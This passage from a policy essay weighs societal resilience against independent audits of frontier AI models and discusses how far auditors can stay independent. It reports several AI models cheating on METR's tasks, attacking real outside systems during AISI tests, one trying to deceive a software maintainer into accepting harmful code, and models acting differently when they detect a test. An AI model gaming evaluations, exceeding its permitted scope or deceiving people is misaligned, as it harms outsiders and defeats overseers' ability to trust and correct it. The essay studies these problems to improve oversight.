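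Anthropic has much less to offer on AI systems that escape human control. In its summary of the proposals, it calls the resilience agenda for this risk and for automated AI research "less developed". It mentions two promising directions: learning to detect and respond to AI systems that act outside their developers' control, and building the means to contain them or shut them down. OpenAI's playbooks address the same problem. An escaped model might copy itself to computers in several countries, so a plan would need to cover how to find the copies and who could lawfully switch them off. For now, if a developer misses a warning, society has few other defences against loss of control.

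### Anthropic's proposals on jobs

Anthropic (2026) published a separate Economic Policy Framework in June, with measures for three levels of unemployment.

At about 5%, it would give more Americans investment accounts, which could include shares in AI companies. It would also introduce wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. If the insurance covered half the gap, a translator who went from $80,000 a year to $50,000 would receive $15,000 a year for a limited time. American evidence suggests that this could pay for itself by getting people back to work sooner, though studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

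If unemployment reached about 10%, unemployment benefits would last longer, and monthly payments would help people whose benefits had run out. Anthropic would also support rules to slow the replacement of workers, as long as the rules applied to every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the company expects governments would need to replace many people's incomes for years, but it does not yet recommend how.

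Good plans also need offices that can carry them out. During the pandemic, many American states took months to start paying emergency unemployment benefits because their computer systems were old. OpenAI's proposed safety net starts with making existing programmes work properly, then adds support that expands automatically.

### Job loss and disasters need different remedies

Writers on AI policy often discuss all these measures together as ways to make society resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, include fair labour markets and a free press in their first group of resilience measures, alongside measures for dealing with cyberattacks. But remedies for job loss and remedies for disasters relate to audits in very different ways.

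Suppose a company replaces 500 accountants with a model that does their work accurately and safely. An auditor could examine the model for a year and find nothing wrong, because the job losses result from the model working as intended. Wage insurance or a public wealth fund would help the accountants, but neither would make an engineered virus less likely or less deadly.

Biosurveillance addresses the same danger as an audit of a model's biological safeguards. If there were a 2% chance that terrorists would use a model to start an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss would be 2,000 lives. An audit that led the developer to fix a safeguard and halved the chance of an attack would save 1,000 lives on average. If the country already had biosurveillance that would catch the outbreak early enough to halve the deaths, the expected loss without the audit would be 1,000 lives, and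 the same audit would save only 500. Because better biosurveillance makes the audit less valuable, it can partly substitute for one, whereas a public wealth fund would not change the audit's value.

The two kinds of remedy overlap a little, but not enough for a safety net to replace checking a dangerous model. Unemployment benefits would support workers whose factory closed after a cyberattack. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that sudden job losses could cause instability that is harder to repair than the original problem.

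Even remedies for disasters may depend on audits. Biosurveillance can detect an outbreak without anyone knowing which model the terrorists used, but responders trying to contain an escaped model need to know that it exists, what it can do and where it is running. If the developer never disclosed the model, an auditor might be the only outsider who could tell them.

### Who would pay

Critics say that societal remedies let developers shift their responsibilities to the public. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that OpenAI accepts responsibility for testing a model before release but leaves the public to deal with the consequences afterwards. He also objects that governments would have to fund safety work that OpenAI once promised to do itself, and that a public wealth fund would give every citizen a financial interest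 in the AI industry's success.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". This makes the policy less intrusive, but it also means that hospitals and taxpayers pay for defences they need partly because of what developers sell.

Several proposals would charge developers or their owners:

- Amodei suggests taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax to pay for a universal basic income, according to Fortune (2026).
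- Anthropic lists a levy on AI use as one possible source of money if unemployment reaches record levels. Governments could base it on computing power, revenue or tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The company does not yet advocate any of these taxes but says it is willing to pay its fair share.
- Brookings describes wider interest in taxing tokens and in giving the public a share of the wealth that AI produces.
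- OpenAI would shift taxes towards capital and gains from AI.
- Narayanan and Kapoor, despite their remark about costs, suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

These proposals answer part of the criticism, but almost all the money would go to people who lose work or income. Anthropic's framework recommends that governments fund biosurveillance and hospital cybersecurity but doesn't propose charging developers for them. OpenAI's short descriptions of its nine resilience ideas don't include such a charge either. The public would therefore pay most of the cost of the remedies that could substitute for audits, except for whatever it recovered through lawsuits.

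Governments could extend the same taxes to cover disaster defences. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.5% would raise $500 million, or 50 times CAISI's current budget. But a flat levy would charge a careful developer at the same rate as a reckless one. To reward care, governments would have to set a lower rate for safer companies, and would need something like an audit to identify them.

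A levy reaches only companies that a government can tax, so it has the same weakness that supporters of the fifth view see in restrictions on developers. If the gang ran a foreign company's published weights on its own computers, it would pay no tax on tokens, and the company might never have paid the levy.

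## Can auditors detect the dangers that matter?

Licences, vetoes, insurance discounts and levies that reward care work only if someone can tell safe developers from careless ones. Auditors can establish quite well what a company has done, but they have much more trouble predicting how a model will behave once people are using it.

### What auditors can establish

Suppose the developer in the hospital example says that it checks every customer's identity and that no employee acting alone can copy the model's weights. An auditor can compare a sample of accounts with the identity records and watch an engineer try to copy the weights. Someone could still deceive the auditor, but she knows what evidence to ask for.

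Testers are also good at finding specific flaws. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. Its staff first thought attackers couldn't use them, but after more work they combined the flaws with another kind of attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using.

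The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025. But the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours.

AISI's testers took six hours to find a dangerous flaw in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw before launch, but AISI could not properly test the final version to confirm the fix, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

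### Why a passed test does not prove a model safe

A failed attack, like a harmless reply, is only weak evidence that a model is safe. If CAISI's staff had stopped when they first judged the two flaws useless, their report on ChatGPT Agent would have been too favorable.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median time was 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. AISI says these models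 can do at least this much, and might do more with better tools or larger budgets.

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

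The number of test runs limits what an audit can rule out. If an auditor runs a model 100 times and sees no harmful behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If customers used the model a million times a day, that would allow up to 30,000 harmful actions daily. After 30,000 runs with no harmful behaviour, the upper limit would still be 100 a day. Both figures assume that the auditor's tasks resemble the customers' tasks, which the auditor often can't know.

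Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much test results depend on the tasks. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Before Astra's public release, AISI tested it in a different simulation, without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

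An official who saw only OpenAI's test results would have thought Astra much safer than Sol, and one who saw only AISI's would have thought the opposite. Both results could be correct. OpenAI designed its test around a known incident, so it may be best at detecting a repeat. AISI also finds past incidents useful for designing tests, but says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still "an urgent and open technical question".

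AISI's finding came from a simulation, but it matters for a release decision because AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside one. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the decision depends heavily on whether they work. AISI adds that containment and monitoring may also be necessary, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

### One model, three scores

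Even a test of ability alone can fail to give a usable number. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on a set of software tasks. It found that Sol cheated, by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task, more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

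| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. The usual rule treats a model that cheated as if it could not have done the task honestly, which may be false. But leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

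METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. This was reasonable, but it meant the independent evaluator's conclusion depended partly on the developer's own figures.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. AI cannot yet take over designing better tests. When METR asked models to invent new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

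### Measuring misuse in a laboratory

To measure directly whether a model helps beginners make biological weapons, someone has to test beginners in a laboratory. An auditor could instead ask the model difficult biology questions, but a model that answers them well might still be little help to a beginner doing laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

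Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). This offers little reassurance, because so few people succeeded that the result is very imprecise. AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet-only group to succeed. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

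Other results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and people with AI generally got further through each procedure. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

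The trial is good evidence that a high score on a biology quiz does not prove a model is dangerous. It is much less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. It ran from June to August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before it ended. The results came out in February 2026. By December 2026, the models the participants started with were about a year and a half old. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

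A developer could not hold back every model for a trial like this. An auditor could use occasional trials to check whether quicker tests predict real results and, if they do, rely on those tests for most releases. But the relationship between test results and trial results might change as models improve or as beginners get better at using them.

### Models that can recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but this assumption can fail. In earlier research, a game-playing program earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. It learned to run to the right and ignored the coin. Anyone who tested the program with the coin in its usual place would have passed it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate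 how a model can produce the right output for the wrong reason.

A frontier model may learn to behave well when it appears to be under test. If it can tell that an auditor is testing it, she can't easily find out how it would behave otherwise. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) described a joint study with OpenAI of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a rule against scheming before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

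But the models also became more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Even if every additional case had prevented a covert action, these cases would explain only 2.2 percentage points of o3's 12.6-point improvement. For o4-mini, they would explain 4.6 of 8.4 points, more than half. These figures include only what the models wrote down, so the real effect could be larger. OpenAI accepts that this growing awareness may have distorted the results.

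The rise was much greater in an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed to improve a model's abilities and included no safety training. The model's recognition of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during that run, without anyone teaching it to notice them. The researchers also found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that this kind of awareness had already influenced the results of real evaluations. AISI calls it the main limitation of its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

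Models also adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. The research lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said newer ones no longer do, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

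Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour in ordinary use, when nothing suggests to the model that it is being tested. Steinhardt objects that sampling real conversations cannot reveal a problem before it happens. Auditors could reasonably do both, using tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared and samples to check whether the tests were realistic.

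Good results are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

### When a test harms outsiders

An auditor can make a test more realistic by giving the model the freedom a real attacker would have, but several incidents in 2026 showed that this can be dangerous. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Someone had misconfigured a third party's testing environment and left it connected to the open internet, Help Net Security reports. In August, two independent testers described further cases in which models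 from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to compromise outsiders' systems, sometimes successfully, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The *Incident Report* from AISI, one of those testers, describes an exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 19 in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

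In the most serious case, a model tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says some attempts came close to succeeding. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

The models had not escaped. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also suggested that the task was impossible without going beyond its limits. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models attacked real targets under these conditions. The set-up weakens any conclusion about how often a publicly available model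 would attack real targets. But AISI had not told the models to deceive anyone, and OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack.

AISI is now restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an outside review by METR. These changes seem clearly worthwhile, though tight restrictions may make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. Auditors need their own safety rules, and a law that requires dangerous tests should specify who pays if a test harms someone outside it.

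### Examining the company as well as the model

Supporters of audits reply that these problems show why auditors need deeper access to a company and should not rely on tests of a finished model.

METR's 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is the best evidence so far for this reply. METR found that the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that an outsider who looked only at public models could have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models made the acceleration clear. He adds that METR's own team had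 not expected it to be so large.

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the investigation that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An auditor may be able to say that a company has reached a point where its own rules require it to act, even if the auditor can't say how dangerous a model is.

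Evidence from deeper access can still be hard to interpret or share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, mainly because it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

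Chiodo doubts that access to files achieves much by itself. He says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, so auditors mainly need to talk to staff. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which few auditors could afford.

Continuous auditing might have let AISI check OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5. An auditor with continuing access could also see how a model behaves in ordinary work, where it is less likely to act as if it were being tested.

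Where tests of a model fail, auditors can sometimes check how the developer trained it. For example, if a developer punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. The model's replies might not reveal this, but the training records would show whether the developer had punished it in this way. METR counts OpenAI's decision not to train models this way among the company's good safety practices. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A more thorough audit would check such answers against the company's records.

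METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators also ask whether AI agents inside a company could do serious harm without being caught. An auditor could estimate this without proving that a model is harmless, by having staff imitate a harmful agent 200 times and counting how often the monitoring team noticed. If the team caught 190 attempts, the company could work to improve that rate, and the auditor could measure it again the next month. The rate would still be an estimate, because a capable model might find a method that the staff had not thought of.

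In the hospital example, the auditor could likewise have testers pose as a criminal gang and measure how quickly the developer closed their accounts. She would learn very little from this if the developer planned to publish the model's weights.

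## Can auditors paid by developers stay independent?

An auditor must be willing to report the dangers she finds, and that may depend on who hires her, who pays her, and who decides whether she can return the next year.

### Why the lenient auditor gets the job

Suppose a developer can choose between two auditors who each charge $1 million a year. The strict auditor finds serious weaknesses in half of the models she examines, and the lenient one finds them in one model out of 20. Each time, repairs delay the release by two months, which costs the developer $100 million. Delays would then cost an average of $50 million per model with the strict auditor and $5 million with the lenient one. A developer choosing on cost would hire the lenient auditor even if the strict one worked for free.

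A lenient auditor risks his reputation, because a weakness he missed could cause a disaster. But the disaster might not happen for years. Suppose he earns $5 million in fees over the next five years and then has a 10% chance of losing $10 million in business. His expected loss is $1 million, much less than he earned. A developer may choose him without either side being dishonest, because he is quicker and easier to work with.

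A developer would have reason to choose a strict auditor over a lenient one if it expected to pay for any disaster its model caused, or if insurers and large customers rejected the lenient auditor's reports. A lenient auditor would have reason to look harder if someone else soon rechecked the work, or if the developer could neither choose nor dismiss the auditor.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best direct evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have an audit every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

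Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. As safeguards, an audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

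The study covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

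Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

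Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the researchers found that these same firms reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer. This is a good reason not to rely on an auditor's character alone.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the results. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries. A market with a handful of AI developers would be very different from the one they studied.

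| Change in Gujarat | Could it work for frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Partly. Officials could choose the auditor, but few organisations are qualified and they have different specialities |
| Fixed payment from a central pool | Yes. There are few developers to collect from, and the sums are small for them |
| Repeat checks | With difficulty. Models change, and two good auditors may choose different tests |
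| Pay for accuracy | Only after someone finds a fair way to measure accuracy |

Repeat checks would need the most adaptation. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but an AI developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model and its safeguards for the second auditor. If six developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean about one repeat annually, so rechecking part of every audit would make more sense.

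A regulator could also test auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. For AI audits, the regulator could have a developer's security staff hide a known weakness in a test copy of a model, or leave one customer out of the deployment records. An auditor who missed the fault might be careless, lenient or unskilled, and the regulator would want to know in each case. But finding a planted fault would not prove that the auditor could find a kind nobody had anticipated.

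### Credit ratings and the case for separating facts from politics

Andrew Freedman of Fathom defends a market of licensed verifiers partly because, he says, it can "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and independent specialists would decide whether a model met that standard. A president who wanted to favour a company would then have to overrule a finding openly rather than ask for a different one.

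In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl calls such insulation fanciful. He points out that vaccines are safe, but the facts have not protected them from politics. This shows that independent findings don't settle political arguments, though Freedman could reply that findings not written by politicians still help. Scholl's objection about money is harder to answer, because verifiers separated from politicians would still be paid by their customers.

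He compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks combined mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency refused to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had government recognition, as licensed verifiers would, but the penalties came late and did not threaten their survival. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017.

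Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that supports the comparison. Strobl and Xia studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Some of Scholl's criticism applies only to Fathom's original, voluntary plan. But very large developers would still choose their verifiers under the federal bill Fathom now supports, so the incentive he describes would remain.

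### Enron's auditor and the toaster laboratory

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, mostly consulting. When one of Andersen's experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the Enron account.

The damage to Andersen's reputation then drove away its customers and put it out of business. But the threat of that damage had not been enough to prevent the audit failure, partly because the staff who kept Enron happy benefited years before the rest of the firm suffered the consequences. Scholl adds that official penalties can also be small, citing the $745,000 fine that FTX's accountants paid after the cryptocurrency exchange failed.

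Congress responded to Enron in 2002 by creating an independent board to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. It also gave a committee of each company's board, rather than its managers, the job of hiring the auditor. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the American securities regulator had supported the idea.

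Product-safety certification has a better reputation, even though manufacturers usually pay for it. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who would lose money if it approved something dangerous. Today a laboratory tests a toaster against a detailed published standard, and its inspectors visit the factory unannounced to check that later toasters match the one it tested. Shops and building inspectors often insist on a recognised safety mark. No experiment like the one in Gujarat has measured how many fires this system has prevented, but people have relied on it for more than a century.

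An auditor paid by its client can still do good work. A laboratory that tests toasters, for example, has thousands of customers, so it can risk losing one, and faulty toasters soon expose careless testing. An AI auditor may have only two customers, no detailed standard to test against, and no failures that reveal its mistakes until a very large one occurs. Insurers could provide some of the missing discipline if they covered frontier models, but so far they have mostly excluded AI.

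### What AI evaluators say about their contracts

Unlike Enron's auditor, most AI evaluators operate as non-profits, according to CNBC, and some accept no fee from the developer. But they still need the developer's permission to get access. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

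NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and AI developers as lopsided. Money can add to the imbalance. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

Developers can also control what evaluators publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outsiders who tested a model before release needed the company's approval to publish their results, and that it had the final say over what appeared in its system cards.

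Evaluators and researchers set out what they wanted instead in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. More than 200 people had signed it by October. They asked for at least five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent of developers, control their own reports, and never accept payment that depends on their findings.
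2. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the board. Developers should be able to remove only sensitive information, within a set time.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure if they reach them.
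5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

Many signatories work for organisations that would benefit from these conditions. Those who do not include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Arvind Narayanan, who generally prefers resilience to restrictions on AI. Freedman also signed.

OpenAI's November agreements meet some of the conditions. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment, controls its own report, and will give the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can publicly list any access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can ask Transluce to cut any non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. If it found that such a model was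 likely to attack another company, it would report this to the board committee but could not tell the public.

Apollo Research negotiated different terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove information that is confidential, but not information that is merely unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other proof, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz. But Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential.

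Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a company under investigation should not be able to set different terms for each investigator. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but without a firm deadline it could also hold back embarrassing news.

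### Jobs, investors and donors

An evaluator who takes no fee from a developer may still hope for a job there. The AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the checklist covers current employment with the developer, but not recent employment or discussions about a future job.

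One member of the METR team that studied Anthropic's research was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but could still answer "No" to the question about current employment. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years, and California's new law covers some kinds of work done for the audited company in the previous 12 months.

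Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. There is no evidence that either company has influenced Goodfire's findings. But an assessor will have difficulty convincing sceptics that it is neutral when its client's rival has invested in it and its client may want to buy it. However, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

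*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how some billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators. Bak-Coleman thinks people would be suspicious of a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. However, many of these charities give because they fear an AI catastrophe, so their influence could just as easily lead evaluators to exaggerate a risk as to play it down. Funding from several unrelated sources would help with both problems.

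Even a completely independent auditor can do little if the audit's questions are too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to cover too little to have changed employers' behaviour. CDT's guidelines for policymakers recommend that audits examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology, Jefferson Public Radio reports. *Assessing AI* (2025), an earlier CDT paper, called for impartial assessors who face no limits on what they investigate or how they describe it.

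### Comparing the remedies

**Assignment by a regulator** most directly addresses the advantage lenient auditors have, because developers can no longer choose them. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. But the Gujarat auditors still had a reason to compete in the second year, when they were paid more for accurate work. A regulator could similarly give more assignments to auditors who found more of the planted faults. Officials might favour auditors who pleased the government, and similar bias is possible when officials do the testing themselves, so the law should require them to publish the reasons for their choices. It should also let a developer reject an auditor only for a specific security risk or conflict of interest.

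Pooled funding would be easy to introduce. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to contribute to a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. But if each developer still chose its own auditor, the auditor would still have almost as much reason to please the developer. Developers also shouldn't control the fund, because they could then reduce it after a critical report.

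Rotating auditors looks like the weakest of these remedies for frontier AI. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were filing false reports, and a developer that must replace one lenient auditor can look for another. A new team would also need months to understand the company's systems. Rotation might still be useful alongside assignment, to keep auditors from becoming too friendly with the developer's staff.

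Making auditors liable would give them a reason to worry about failures that appear years later. But full liability could drive good organisations out of the market, and the FRONTIER Act nearly does the opposite, shielding licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. A middle course would be to hold back part of each fee. If a fund kept 20% of a $5 million annual fee for five years, the auditor would eventually have $5 million at stake, enough to matter without bankrupting it.

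Protecting publication is especially important for evaluators who accept no fee, since neither pooled funding nor a withheld fee would affect them. A law could give them a right to publish their conclusions, let an outside official settle disputes over redactions, and bar developers from excluding an evaluator without a good reason. The ban on exclusion matters most, because an evaluator who has the right to publish this year's report may still soften it if they expect to lose access next year.

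Under the White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. The accord doesn't require any of these remedies and leaves the choice to each company. A company could still reduce the conflict of interest by having its board committee choose the auditor, signing a multi-year contract that managers cannot end early, and publishing the terms.

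## When does prevention do better than repair?

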